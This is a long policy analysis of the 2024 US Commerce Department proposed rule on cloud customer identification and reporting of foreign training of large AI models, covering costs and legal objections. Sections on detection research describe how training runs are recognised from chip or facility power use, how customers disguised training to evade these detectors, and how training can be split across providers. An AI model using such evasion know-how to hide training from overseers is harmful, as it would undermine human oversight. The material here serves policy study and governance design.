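Crowell & Moring's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer* reads the rule as requiring providers to track every customer's identity but verify only the foreign ones. That matches the preamble, but the rule's text is less clear. One clause exempts an account if the provider "verifies", by the same methods it uses for foreigners, that the customer and all beneficial owners are US persons. Under a strict reading, a provider would have to check Americans' documents too. A provider that read the clause more loosely might accept an American address and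 payment card, which a foreign hacker can steal. ITIF had warned about this choice in 2021, and the proposal did not resolve it.

### Verification, refusal and records

For the Delaware company, the provider would next have to verify the Brazilian owner's identity. It could use documents such as a passport, other methods such as a database search, or both. The proposed rule does not list acceptable documents. Each provider would choose methods based on the risks of its products and customers, as long as they gave it a reasonable belief that it knew who the customer was. The department asked whether it should refer providers to the National Institute of Standards and Technology's digital identity guidelines, which would have given them a common standard.

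This flexibility answered the industry's request for a risk-based approach. It would also let two providers comply with checks of very different quality, and a hacker would look for the provider with the weaker checks.

The proposed rule requires providers to verify a customer's identity before opening an account. But it also requires them to set terms for customers who use an account during verification, such as restricted permissions or closer monitoring. A hacker might need only a few days of such access. The department asked whether to allow it at all.

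If the check failed, the provider would have to follow its own written procedures on when to refuse or close an account. The procedures could allow the account to stay open under monitoring, at least for a time. The provider would also need a way to help legitimate customers who failed the check or whose identity someone else had used.

The provider would keep the customer's details, a copy or description of any document it relied on, the results of other checks and an explanation of how it resolved any discrepancy. Only employees who needed the records could see them. The provider would keep them for at least two years after the account closed or after anyone last used it. The SolarWinds hackers went unnoticed for nine months to a year, so two years would have been long enough in that case. But if an account went unused for two years, the provider might delete the records while the account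 was still open. The department asked whether a foreign customer who came back after two years should have to supply the information again.

Customers would have to tell the provider when they added a beneficial owner, and the provider would periodically check that its information was still accurate. The proposal is less clear about accounts that already existed when the rule took effect. The preamble includes existing customers in the data collection, while the list in the rule's text applies to "potential" customers. The text would also require providers to report how many foreign customers remained unverified, which suggests that they could not ignore older accounts. The department expected to require compliance within a year of publishing a final rule.

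### Which companies and services the rule covered

The proposed rule uses the 2021 order's definition of an IaaS product, which requires that the customer be able to "deploy and run software that is not predefined".

In the preamble, the department interpreted this more broadly. It wanted to cover content delivery networks, which keep copies of a website's files on servers near its visitors. It also wanted to cover proxy services, which pass on a user's traffic so that the destination receives the proxy's IP address instead of the user's, and services that translate domain names into IP addresses. It excluded companies that only register domain names.

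Proxies are an obvious target for the rule because hackers use them to hide where they are. But many proxy customers cannot run their own software on the provider's machines, so a proxy company could argue that the rule's text does not cover its product, whatever the preamble says. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warned that the definition might also cover storage and platform services if customers can run their own software on them.

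American resellers count as US providers, so they would have to identify their own customers. A company that only resells could adopt its supplier's customer identification program, if the supplier agreed, instead of writing its own.

Foreign subsidiaries of American providers would not count as US providers, an exclusion commenters had requested in 2021, but the department said so only in the preamble. The text of the rule covers foreign branches of American companies, so a provider's obligations in Ireland would depend on whether it operated there through a branch or a separate Irish company. A provider could therefore avoid the rule for some foreign customers by contracting with them through a subsidiary. This might not work for capacity in the United States, because a subsidiary that held an account with its parent and resold that capacity might count as a foreign reseller.

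### Duties over foreign resellers

American providers would have to ensure that each foreign reseller had a written CIP that met largely the same standards as their own. If the department asked for a reseller's CIP, the provider would have ten days to supply it.

Under the preamble, a provider would have to end its relationship with a reseller within 30 days of receiving evidence that the reseller had no working CIP. The proposed rule's text, however, would give the reseller a chance to fix the problem. The provider would have to take steps to close the account when it received such evidence, or evidence that the reseller was not trying in good faith to prevent hacking. It would have to end the relationship within 30 days if it knew that the reseller had not corrected the problem.

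It would also apply if keeping the reseller "otherwise increases the risk" of hacking through the provider's products. Almost any reseller increases that risk a little, so a cautious provider might drop small foreign resellers rather than argue about how much risk is too much.

"Knowledge" has the same meaning as in the export control regulations. It includes awareness of a high probability, which officials can infer when a company deliberately avoids the facts. A provider that refused to open a reseller's letters therefore could not rely on its ignorance. But most of the information about a reseller's customers would come from the reseller, and a dishonest reseller could send a good written program and not follow it.

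### What providers would send to the department

Each provider would file a certification form describing how it verifies foreign customers and detects hacking. The form would also state how many customers the provider has, list its foreign resellers and say how many foreign accounts it had not verified. The provider would have to explain its plans for those accounts and give the date it would close them if verification kept failing. This would make it harder to leave an unverified account open indefinitely, even though the rules on closure are loose.

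Providers would renew the certification every year, for themselves and their resellers, and report important changes in between. They would have to confirm that they had updated the CIP for new products and threats. A new provider could not give any foreign customer an account until it had filed the form. The department could inspect a CIP, request an audit and recommend changes. If it was still concerned, it could review the provider's transactions under its existing powers over information technology supply chains. Nixon Peabody's *Overview of the new rules regulating infrastructure as a service* (2024) points out that the rule would have been part of those supply-chain regulations, not the export controls.

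The certification forms would not routinely list customers' names. Unlike banks, providers would have no duty to report suspicious customers to the government, although the department asked whether they should report "red flags". Investigators would usually still have to get a hacker's records from the provider. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024), Under Secretary Alan Estevez presented the proposal as a way to prevent hackers from using American clouds. The identification program would do more to help investigators after an attack than to prevent one, because the provider would be more likely to have useful records.

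### Exemptions for good security

A provider could avoid the CIP by setting up an "Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program" and persuading the Secretary of Commerce that it followed good security practices. Under the program, the provider would look for signs of hacking, such as suspicious identity documents or unusual account activity, and respond by contacting the customer, suspending the account or calling the police. The provider's senior management or board would have to approve and oversee the program.

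The secretary would consult the defense, justice, homeland security and intelligence chiefs before deciding whether to grant an exemption. Providers would have a stronger application if they voluntarily cooperated with criminal investigations or belonged to a consortium where providers analyze shared data on threats without exposing customers' personal information. The secretary could withdraw an exemption at any time, and exempt providers would still have to report large AI training runs by foreigners.

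According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Proposed Rulemaking by U.S. Department of Commerce Introduces New Obligations* (2024), these requirements might make an exemption more burdensome than the CIP itself. That seems likely for a small company, but a large provider already has teams that look for fraud and abuse, so it would have less to build.

An exemption would also defeat much of the purpose of the 2021 order. An exempt provider might catch more hackers than one that checks passports, but it could have only an email address and a card number for those it missed. The proposed rule is also unclear about what an exemption covers. One paragraph would release a provider from nearly the whole rule, another from only the CIP and its certifications, and a third from those and the department's inspections.

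### Imposing a special measure

The two special measures from the 2021 order would let the secretary restrict or ban accounts for people in a particular foreign country, or for a particular foreign person. The secretary could open an inquiry on the department's own initiative or after a referral from another agency or a provider. After consulting other departments, the secretary would issue an unclassified written determination and have to notify two congressional committees within ten days. A measure would expire after 365 days unless the secretary published an extension. Cleary Gottlieb noted that the proposal did not name any country.

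The department borrowed partly from the Treasury's procedures for economic sanctions. The text contains no procedure for a person subject to a measure to contest it.

The preamble and the rule text disagree on timing. According to the preamble, a determination would take effect 30 days after publication. Under the text, the secretary would impose the measure as soon as the determination is issued, but providers would not have to act on it for at least 180 days. The 180 days probably came from the 2021 order, which counted them only once, from the date of the final rules. Because the text counts them from each determination, a hacker would get half a year's public notice before any provider had to close the account. A measure against a country or a large reseller could still work after that delay, since neither can easily change its identity, but a measure against a hacking group that changes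 servers within days would be almost useless.

### Penalties

Violations would carry the penalties of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The maximum civil penalty per violation is $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The adjusted figure rose from $368,136 to $377,700 on 15 January 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). If a provider broke the rule in selling $5 million of computing to one customer, the maximum would be $10 million. The proposed rule does not explain how to count violations, so failing to check 100 customers could be one violation or 100.

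The company would have 30 days to respond before the secretary made a final decision. Anyone who willfully broke the rule could face a criminal fine of up to $1 million, up to 20 years in prison, or both.

The proposed rule lists continuing to deal with a foreign reseller that lacks a CIP as a violation, without explicitly requiring that the provider know the CIP is missing. This is not fully consistent with the section on resellers, where the duty to terminate depends largely on what the provider knows.

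### How the department estimated the cost

The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that the rule would cost American companies between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is so wide mainly because the department did not know how many companies the rule would cover.

The low estimate assumes 25 core providers. The high estimate adds all 1,812 companies that the Census Bureau classed as telecommunications resellers in 2020, for a total of 1,837. The department acknowledged that most of these resellers probably do not resell cloud services, and it had no data on how many do.

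| Annual cost to US companies | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Learning about the rule | $3,004 | $397,308 |
| Developing a CIP | $25,122 | $2,307,484 |
| Carrying out the CIP | $77,880 | $71,532,780 |
| Updating the CIP | $97,440 | $72,789,288 |
| Annual certifications | $34,580 | $6,644,429 |
| Teaching foreign resellers the requirements | $13,082 | $2,883,744 |
| Handling reports on resellers and AI training | $25,525 | $15,155,250 |
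| Total | $276,633 | $171,710,283 |

The table spreads one-time costs over ten years at a 7 percent discount rate. The low end of the department's range is slightly below the table's total because it comes from a second version that uses a 3 percent rate.

Most of the high estimate comes from two lines. For carrying out the CIP, the calculation is

1,837 firms × 1,000 new accounts × 0.33 hours × $118 = $71.5 million.

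The $118 hourly rate is the average wage of an operations manager, doubled to cover benefits and overhead. At 20 minutes (0.33 hours), each check costs about $39. The estimated cost of updates is slightly larger because the department assumed every firm would revise its CIP three times a year, at $13,208 each time.

The number of accounts is the weakest assumption. In the low estimate, 20 of the 25 core providers check 100 new accounts each, or 2,000 a year in total. That is hard to believe if the core group includes Amazon, Microsoft and Google. If the 25 providers instead opened an average of 100,000 foreign accounts each a year, checking them at $39 per account would cost about $97 million. That is more than the department's high estimate for the same work, even without counting telecommunications resellers.

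On the other hand, a large provider would use software rather than have a manager spend 20 minutes on each customer, so the cost per check would probably be far below $39. The true cost for the large providers could be almost anywhere in the department's range or above it.

### Costs missing from the estimate

The department's estimate for carrying out the CIP covers only new accounts and excludes the work of identifying existing customers. For a provider that has served foreign customers for years, that work could be the largest task in the first year.

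The department's cost estimate also has no separate line for sorting American customers from foreign ones. If one in five new customers is foreign, a firm with 1,000 new foreign accounts also has 4,000 new American ones. Spending five minutes sorting each American customer would cost about $39,300 a year at the department's hourly rate. The department estimates that checking the 1,000 foreign customers would cost $38,940, so the sorting could double the cost of this step.

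The department counted staff time but not the cost of buying identity-checking software or secure storage. It left out foreign resellers' spending on their own programs because that cost falls on foreign companies, though the resellers would probably pass some of it on. It also did not estimate sales lost to foreign competitors.

The high estimate comes to about $93,000 a year per firm. That is trivial for Microsoft but close to a full salary at a small reseller. About 99 percent of the telecommunications resellers had fewer than 500 employees. The department considered excluding small companies but rejected the idea because hackers could then rent from them.

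The department's estimate of the government's costs contains an arithmetic error. It assumed that two officials, at $102.30 an hour each, would each spend ten hours on each of 500 notifications, and gave the total as $409,200. The total should be $1,023,000. The stated figure would be right if each official spent four hours per notification.

The department did not estimate the benefits in dollars because it lacked the data. At the high estimate of its cost, the rule would have to prevent at least $171.7 million of damage a year to pay for itself. A single serious attack can cost more than that, but nobody had shown how many attacks the checks would stop or help solve.

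## The 2024 proposed rule: reporting foreign customers who train large AI models

The proposed rule would also have required American cloud providers to tell the Commerce Department about foreign customers who train large AI models. Under section 7.308, a provider would have had to file a report whenever it had "knowledge" of a transaction by, for or on behalf of a foreign person that "results or could result" in the training of a covered model. Depending on how officials interpreted those words, the department might have received a handful of reports a year or thousands.

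### Which deals count

The rule defines a transaction as any transfer of value, "whether proposed or completed". A signed contract would be enough, so many reports would be due before any training began. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave four examples of deals that count:

- A foreign company signs a contract to train a model on an American provider's machines, and the planned model meets the department's technical conditions.
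- An American provider invests in a foreign company and pays partly in cloud credits, with reason to believe that the company will use them to train such a model.
- An American company trains a model for a foreign one. The plan is below the conditions at first, but changes in the training or new findings about the model's abilities suggest that the model will meet them after all.
- An American company trains a covered model for a foreign one on machines in a third company's building. The company that does the training has to report it.

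Deals like the one in the second example are common between cloud companies and AI developers. They create a conflict of interest, because a provider that owns part of its customer has less reason to scrutinize what the customer does. The third example means that a provider could not assess a project only once, at signing. The fourth suggests that the rule would probably not cover a foreign laboratory that brought its own chips to an American building and rented only space and power, since the landlord sells no computing.

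The words "on behalf of" seem to cover a foreign laboratory that rents through its American subsidiary. But another section exempts accounts from the whole rule if the customer and all its beneficial owners are US persons. Beneficial owners are individuals, so a subsidiary could pass this test if no single person owned 25 percent of its foreign parent and an American ran the subsidiary. The provider would then have to decide whether someone at the parent exercised "substantial control".

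### What the provider would report, and when

Each report would start with the customer details that providers collect for the identity checks, plus the places from which the request to train came and the "ultimate" beneficial owner. It would also have to include:

- the estimated number of operations in the training run
- the expected start and completion dates
- training practices, including the type of AI chip
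- policies for protecting the model's weights, and any incident in the past four years in which someone gained unauthorized access to weights or source code.

The text does not specify whether the last item concerns the customer's security, the provider's or both. If it concerns the customer's security, the provider would have to ask the customer about past thefts and certify the answer as "true, correct, and complete". In the preamble, the department describes a much shorter report, with only the customer's details and the existence of the training run, and asks what else to require.

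Neither version includes the training data, the model's purpose or the results of safety tests. The department could learn, for example, that a French laboratory planned to perform 2 × 10²⁶ operations between June and August, but not how well the model could hack. It could ask for more information about national security risks, though the provider could often only pass the questions on to the customer.

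| Filing | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Provider's first report | 15 days after the transaction or after learning of it |
| Foreign reseller's report to its provider | 15 days after the transaction or after learning of it |
| Provider's delivery of that report to the department | 30 days after the transaction |
| Answer to a request for more information | 15 days after the request |
| Correction of a report that was wrong when filed | 15 days after learning of the error |

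Suppose the French laboratory signs its contract on 1 March and plans to start training on 1 June. The provider's report would be due on 16 March, eleven weeks before the start. That is useful warning, but the laboratory could start on time even if no one in Washington had read the report. If the provider knew nothing of the laboratory's plans and only counted operations until they passed a threshold, its report might arrive after training had ended.

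Providers would have to correct a report only if it was wrong when filed. If the laboratory decided in July to double its training run, the provider would have no clear duty to update the report, because the original estimate was accurate at the time.

The 30-day deadline is poorly drafted for resellers because it runs from the transaction, even if no one learns of it until later. If a reseller in Malaysia discovered a training run on the 40th day, its American provider would already be late. The provider would also have to make "all reasonable efforts" to ensure that its resellers complied. If it found evidence of a violation, it would notify the reseller and ask for proof that the reseller had complied or fixed the problem. If further evidence showed a continuing violation, the provider would have to suspend service until the reseller gave adequate assurances. The suspension would also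 cut off the reseller's other customers, including those who only host websites.

The proposed rule mainly required providers to report. But when the department inspected a provider, it could also consider how likely foreigners were to train covered models there and recommend measures against "any risk" of that. A provider that ignored the recommendation could expect more inspections. The rule contained no explanation of why training that it otherwise permitted was a risk to reduce.

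### How much a provider has to know

The rule uses the same standard of "knowledge" for these reports as for resellers. A provider has to report if it is aware of a high probability that a transaction is covered, and it can't avoid that duty by deliberately staying ignorant.

This standard is fairly demanding because the government has to show more than carelessness, but the words "could result" weaken it. A provider that rents 100,000 H100s to a foreign customer knows that the deal *could* result in a covered model, whatever the customer says the chips are for. A literal reading would therefore require a report on every rental that large. The four examples point to a narrower reading, because in each one the American company knows the customer's plans or has reason to believe that the model will qualify. A provider worried about a penalty might still report every large rental, much as banks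 file reports that nobody uses.

The preamble adds to the confusion by describing a violation as failing to report when a provider "knows or should know" of the transaction. "Should know" suggests a negligence standard, which could cover a provider that honestly missed a training run because its monitoring was worse than its competitors'.

The proposed rule would require each provider to describe in its annual certification the tools and procedures it uses to detect covered training runs, though it doesn't explicitly order providers to monitor customers for training. A provider with no such tools would have to say so. The rule sets no minimum standard for the tools, so a provider that installs a good detector would take on more duties than one that doesn't, because it would know about more training runs. The department asked for ideas about "red flags" that would create a presumption of covered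 training. A simple one, such as an order for more than a certain number of connected chips, would have given providers a clearer rule to follow.

### Training, and the model that counts

"Training" means any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power. The definition has no minimum size and includes both pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, and fine-tuning, in which a developer adjusts a finished model with a smaller set of data.

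The proposed rule would cover a model only if it meets the technical conditions of a dual-use foundation model or has other "technical parameters of concern", and also has abilities that could help with hacking. The department's list of these abilities includes finding software vulnerabilities, controlling hacked machines remotely, tricking people into revealing information and producing disinformation. Any competent language model can write a phishing email or a false news story, so the list excludes few language models.

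The department planned to later publish technical conditions that would determine which models were covered. It gave only one example of a possible condition, that pre-training the model used more than some amount of compute. The department's definition did not include the executive order's interim threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A model that met the published conditions would automatically be covered, but the text does not clearly exclude a model that failed them.

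The department called its future determination "binding" and said it would issue the conditions as "interpretive rules". Agencies can publish interpretive rules without first asking for comments, so the department could have updated the conditions quickly as the technology changed. But courts do not treat such rules as having the force of law. A numerical threshold for when a company must report to the government, and may be fined, looks more like an ordinary regulation, and a provider could have challenged it on that ground.

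### Three foreign customers

The French laboratory is the easiest case because its deal would be reportable on almost any reading of the rule. If it rents 100,000 H100s for two months, it can perform about 2 × 10²⁶ operations. The provider might learn the plan from the contract, and even if the customer says nothing, the provider can tell from the chip-hours it bills that the run is possible. The laboratory could still avoid a report by renting from the provider's French subsidiary, because the rule does not treat foreign subsidiaries as American providers.

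A Brazilian software company is harder to classify. It downloads a large open model, meaning one with published weights, and fine-tunes it for a day on eight H100s. At the 40 percent efficiency assumed earlier, this takes about 2.7 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly 1/370,000 of the order's threshold. Fine-tuning counts as training under the rule. If the department's condition included pre-training compute, and the original developer had used more than 10²⁶ operations, the Brazilian company would be training a covered model on hardware that costs a few hundred dollars a day. The order's interim test would probably exclude this case because it also requires a very large cluster.

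There are arguments for both results. Thousands of reports about companies that adapt open models to answer customers' questions would be a nuisance to everyone, and the models would be freely available anyway. But fine-tuning is a cheap way to remove a model's safeguards or improve its hacking ability, which is the danger the order was meant to address. The provider usually can't see which model a customer has loaded, so it would have no knowledge of this unless the customer told it. The reports would come mostly from providers that offer fine-tuning as a managed service.

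Suppose a Korean company rents the same kind of cluster as the French laboratory but uses it only to run a chatbot. This is inference, not training, because the model does not learn from the questions it answers. The provider has to report this under the literal reading, since the cluster could train a covered model, but not under the narrow one. The provider also has to decide whether to believe what the customer says about its use of the cluster. Training and inference are not fully distinct either. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model produce many answers, scores them and then adjusts the model, so much of the work of training consists of running the model.

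### What providers already record

In March 2024, while the department was still accepting comments, *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examined what cloud providers could find out about such customers. Three of the lead authors, Lennart Heim, Tim Fist and Janet Egan, had all proposed customer checks the year before, so they were not neutral, but the paper went into much more technical detail than the department had.

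They described four roles for a provider. As a *securer*, it protects models and data from theft. As a *record keeper*, it stores information about customers and their use of compute. As a *verifier*, it checks who customers are and whether their work matches what they have declared. As an *enforcer*, it limits or cuts off customers who break the rules.

The proposed rule mostly used the second role and part of the third. Its special measures would have made providers enforcers too, but only against foreign persons or countries linked to hacking. No provision required a provider to stop a training run because the model might later be dangerous. Heim and colleagues wanted to add such a power, along with records on American customers who use compute at the same scale. The order required developers to report on themselves but specified no way to verify the reports, and providers could then check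 them. A provider might, for example, refuse a very large order until the developer proved that it had notified the government.

The researchers reviewed privacy policies and interviewed staff at six commercial providers to learn what data they hold:

| Data | Does the provider have it? | Can a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, IP addresses | Yes | Much of it |
| Type of hardware and hours of use | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
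| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, probably at a cost in performance |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | At some providers | Partly, probably at a cost in performance |
| The customer's code and data | Not normally | Not applicable |

The identity checks rely on the first row, which is the easiest to fake, while reports on AI training could rely mainly on the second, which is the hardest to fake. A provider can therefore tell more easily that a customer has used enough compute to train a large model than who the customer is.

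A provider can calculate a customer's compute from chip-hours or use measurements, such as the chips' instruction counters or the amount of data that moves through their memory. Either method gives only an upper limit on the compute used in any single training run.

A provider can't normally determine what data a customer used, which model it ran or whether it tested the model for dangerous abilities. To find out, it would have to look at the customer's code and data, which Heim and colleagues considered unacceptable to do routinely. They hoped that confidential computing would eventually let a customer prove such facts without revealing anything else, but developers had not yet shown that this works at scale. Until then, a provider could report that a model was large but couldn't tell whether it was useful for hacking.

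### Telling training from inference

Few customers rent tens of thousands of chips in one fast network, so a provider can narrow the search by chip count. It can then look for the patterns of data traffic that Heim and Egan described to the department in 2023, and for chips that stay about equally busy for weeks. Several of the six providers already collected this kind of information to improve their services.

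In 2024 there was little evidence that software could recognize the pattern. The best came from a public dataset of more than 3,000 jobs on a computing cluster at MIT. Classifiers trained on it could tell which of ten types of AI model a job used with 95 percent accuracy, but their task was not to distinguish training from inference. Heim and colleagues also warned that researchers had run most of the jobs themselves, under more controlled conditions than in a commercial data center, and that even a 5 percent error rate might be too high.

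Suppose, for example, that 1,000 foreign customers rent large clusters and ten of them are training covered models. A classifier that is right 95 percent of the time would catch nine or ten of those, but it would also flag about 50 of the other 990. Only about one in six flagged customers would be training a covered model. Heim and colleagues therefore suggested that providers first ask large customers what they are doing, use the classifier to check the answers, and investigate when the two don't match or the classifier's result is uncertain.

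Later researchers have concentrated on electricity. During training, thousands of chips compute at the same time, pause to exchange results and start again, so their power use peaks together. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centers in which these joint peaks left room for only about 3 percent more equipment on the same power supply, while inference left room for about 21 percent more. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), training can keep a facility near full power for days or months, while the power used for inference varies randomly.

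Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tested whether a single chip's power use can distinguish training from other work. They clamped a sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open models in training and inference, and of 25 workloads unrelated to AI. Their classifier distinguished the three groups with 97 percent accuracy on models it had not seen. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in power use when the chip updates the model's weights.

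They then tried to disguise training as inference in four ways. For three of the disguises, a classifier trained on examples of the others caught at least 99 percent of the training. For the fourth, it caught between 48 and 88 percent, which rose to at least 98 percent after the researchers added a rule aimed at the drop in power. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. Gargiulo and Kulp also report that Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari, who used the chip's own sensors instead, averaged 98.2 percent accuracy across 20 disguises but 42.6 percent against the hardest.

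Putting a sensor on every chip would be impractical in a data center with 100,000 chips. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) asked whether one power meter for the whole facility could be enough. A training run repeats its cycle about once a second, and their method tracks this rhythm even when it drifts. When the runs were not disguised, the method detected at least 96 percent of them in five-minute samples, with false alarms in 1 percent of samples without a run.

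With a one percent false-alarm rate for each five-minute sample, a facility that only served users would set off about three false alarms a day, because a day contains 288 samples. The researchers combined the samples over a full day, which cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1 percent per run and still caught at least 87 percent of runs that used the best disguise they found. In small experiments, that disguise required two to nearly four times as much compute to reach the same result. The extra compute would be a strong deterrent for a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

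These results are promising, but neither detector has been tested on a large working cluster. Gargiulo and Kulp used one chip and models of at most 21 billion parameters. Kimpson and colleagues used simulated power data, in which a single job took 90 percent of the computing power. They also found that other work with a regular rhythm can look like training.

Both studies address a harder problem than the Commerce Department's, because they assume that the data center's owner is hiding something, perhaps from inspectors under an international treaty. A cloud provider owns the building, the meters and the network, and only the customer has a reason to deceive it. It can also measure each customer's machines separately and compare the result with the invoice. An honest provider could therefore probably recognize a covered training run at one of its sites today, even if the customer lied about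 it, though a provider that had invested in the customer might prefer not to check.

### Training spread over several sites

Detection gets much harder when a customer divides the work among several providers. Ordinary training is hard to split because the chips exchange results so often, but newer methods need far less communication. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet at sites that exchanged results only once every 38 minutes. The paper concludes that providers might spot such a project from the amount of data it sends and the addresses it contacts. It also concludes that this would be difficult unless providers shared information, and that a customer could probably disguise the pattern.

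The known examples so far are small. INTELLECT-1 has 10 billion parameters and was trained on about a trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Training it took about 6 × 10²² operations, by the usual rule of six per parameter per token. That is less than a thousandth of the order's threshold. INTELLECT-1 shows that the method works, but not that anyone could use it to train a leading model in secret.

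Heim and colleagues thought that a well-chosen threshold would discourage developers from splitting a training run across providers. Each new generation of models typically needs about ten times as much compute as the last. If the threshold is just above what the current generation needs, a developer training a next-generation model would need more than ten providers to stay below it at each one, and few providers have that much capacity. However, a developer training a model only slightly above the threshold would need just two providers.

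They also recommended that providers record how fast a customer can compute, as well as the total computation it uses. A customer that rents enough chips to reach 10²⁶ operations in 90 days would then stand out on the first day, even if it switched providers halfway through. This works well against customers who use providers one after another, but does little about those who use many smaller clusters at once.

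*The Closing Window* (2026) considers what governments could do if dangerous models could be trained that way. They could monitor smaller clusters, limit the memory of unmonitored ones, have internet companies look for suspicious traffic or leave the search to intelligence agencies. Each option would involve watching many more people than a rule for the largest cloud customers. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the internet governance scholar Milton Mueller argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that controlling it would require control over computing in general, which he considers unrealistic at best. His conclusion goes too far for models that still need tens of thousands of chips in one place, but it would be stronger if methods like INTELLECT-1's worked at a much larger scale.

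The proposed rule did not address training runs split across providers. A provider that knew its share was part of a larger project would probably have had to report it, but one that didn't know would have filed nothing, so the department would have had no partial reports to combine.

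## Objections in the public comments

The Commerce Department accepted comments on the proposed rule until 29 April 2024. It received 522 submissions, according to Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024), compared with 21 in 2021. Trade groups for cloud, software and hosting companies opposed much of the proposal, as did some civil liberties and consumer groups. A few think tanks supported it with changes, and copyright owners wanted it to cover more companies.

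Eleven associations signed a joint letter, including the technology trade group CCIA (2024), which published it, the US Chamber of Commerce, and groups that represent Japanese electronics companies and German industry. They thought identity checks would do little against hackers and would make foreign customers trust American clouds less. They also asked the department to split the rule in two so that it could rework the reporting requirements for AI training separately. Several groups, including the Consumer Technology Association (2024), filed their own comments.

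### Customer records and the Stored Communications Act

The most serious legal objection concerned the reports on AI training. Salgado and Litt (2024) set it out in *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem*, six days before the comment deadline. Richard Salgado had directed law enforcement and information security at Google, and Robert Litt had been the top lawyer in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

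The Stored Communications Act of 1986 covers companies that offer computer storage or processing to the public, which seems to include IaaS providers. These companies may not give customer records to the government unless it has a subpoena, court order or warrant, the customer consents, or a narrow exception applies, such as an imminent danger to life. But the proposed rule would have made IaaS providers send the department a foreign customer's name, address and payment details within 15 days, even if none of these conditions was met. A regulation can't override a statute, and Salgado and Litt argued that the emergency powers law behind the rule doesn't override the 1986 act either, because it is older and more general.

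The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a civil liberties group, made this its main objection. It added that the government might need a court order, not just a subpoena, to get the internet addresses a customer used to access an account. It wanted the department to drop the reports, limit them to companies outside the act, or explain why they were lawful. The joint letter, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024) raised the same conflict.

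Salgado and Litt pointed out that the department had not acknowledged the problem in either the rule or its preamble. The department's best reply would probably have been that providers could require foreign customers to consent to the reports in their contracts, but a court might not accept consent that a regulation forces on customers. It would be safer to require customers to report their own training runs and forbid providers from accepting very large orders without proof of the report, since the act restricts only what providers disclose about customers. The department could therefore probably have met this objection by redrafting the rule, and still collected most of the information.

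The identity checks don't have this problem, as the Center for Democracy & Technology acknowledged, because the records would stay with the provider. But Egan and Heim's plan to have providers report high-risk customers would have faced it. Banks can file such reports because Congress passed a law requiring them to.

The Consumer Choice Center's *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024) argued that the rule also violated the Constitution, because providers would have to notify law enforcement without a judge's order or any suspicion of a crime. This partly misreads the proposal, which made cooperation with criminal investigators voluntary and counted it toward an exemption. The argument applies better to the mandatory AI reports, but the Supreme Court upheld record-keeping and reporting duties for banks in 1974.

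### Americans who must show that they are not foreign

Several commenters repeated the 2021 objection that a provider can't identify its foreign customers without also checking its American ones. The Center for Democracy & Technology concluded that few documents prove citizenship or permanent residence: a US passport, a green card and possibly a birth certificate. A driver's license doesn't prove either, because foreign visitors can get one. Providers would keep copies of customers' documents to protect themselves in an audit, and stolen copies could endanger customers such as journalists and dissidents.

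The center's list of documents is too short, because the proposed rule also counts anyone located in the United States as a US person, and a license with a current American address is reasonable evidence of location. But the center was right that the rule should specify what counts as proof. The center also asked the department to make providers destroy the documents promptly after checking them, which would remove much of the risk to Americans with little downside.

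The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), whose members are mostly small and medium-sized hosting and internet companies, argued that the department had no authority over dealings between Americans. The emergency powers law covers only transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest. The department could have replied that providers have to ask American customers a few questions to find the foreign ones. Companies already screen American customers against sanctions lists, many of which have the same legal basis.

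The coalition wanted providers to be able to treat a customer as American if the customer signed up from an American internet address, had an American billing address or claimed to be a US person. This would spare Americans nearly all the trouble, but a foreign hacker could pass by falsely claiming to be American. The department could require something stricter without demanding passports from everyone, but no wording would make the check both effortless for Americans and hard for foreigners to evade. The objection therefore applies to the design of the 2021 order itself, which required checks on foreigners only.

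### European data protection

The Center for Democracy & Technology thought the proposed rule conflicted with the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The rule would require providers to keep foreign customers' details for two years after an account closed, while the GDPR requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and often to delete data they no longer use. The center asked the department to make providers collect less data and keep it for a shorter time.

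The Bureau of Industry and Security had replied to similar comments from 2021 that the information was either not protected or fell under an exemption, without saying which information or which exemption. Names and home addresses are personal data. The GDPR lets companies process data to meet a legal obligation, but only one under European or member-state law, so an American provider would need another justification. It might well find one, since preventing fraud can be a legitimate reason to process data. European law requires banks to keep customer records for five years, so a two-year period isn't obviously excessive. The department could have reduced the conflict by shortening the list and explaining the purpose of each item.

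The industry was more worried about the political reaction in Europe. In July 2023 the European Commission had approved the new framework for data transfers to the United States, which was still under negotiation in 2021. The Chamber feared that a rule that looked like new surveillance would provoke a response from the EU and might, for example, strengthen support for a European cloud certification scheme, drafts of which would have required foreign providers to keep data in Europe. ITIF predicted in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* that France would use the rule to justify excluding American providers, as it had already used the CLOUD Act, an American law on access to data stored abroad.

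The identity checks would have created more records that American investigators could demand, but no new power to demand them. Europeans had more reason to object to the reports on AI training, which would have gone straight to the government. Most of these reports would have been about companies, which the GDPR does not protect, but each would also have included details about individual owners and contacts.

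### Blogs, private networks and resellers

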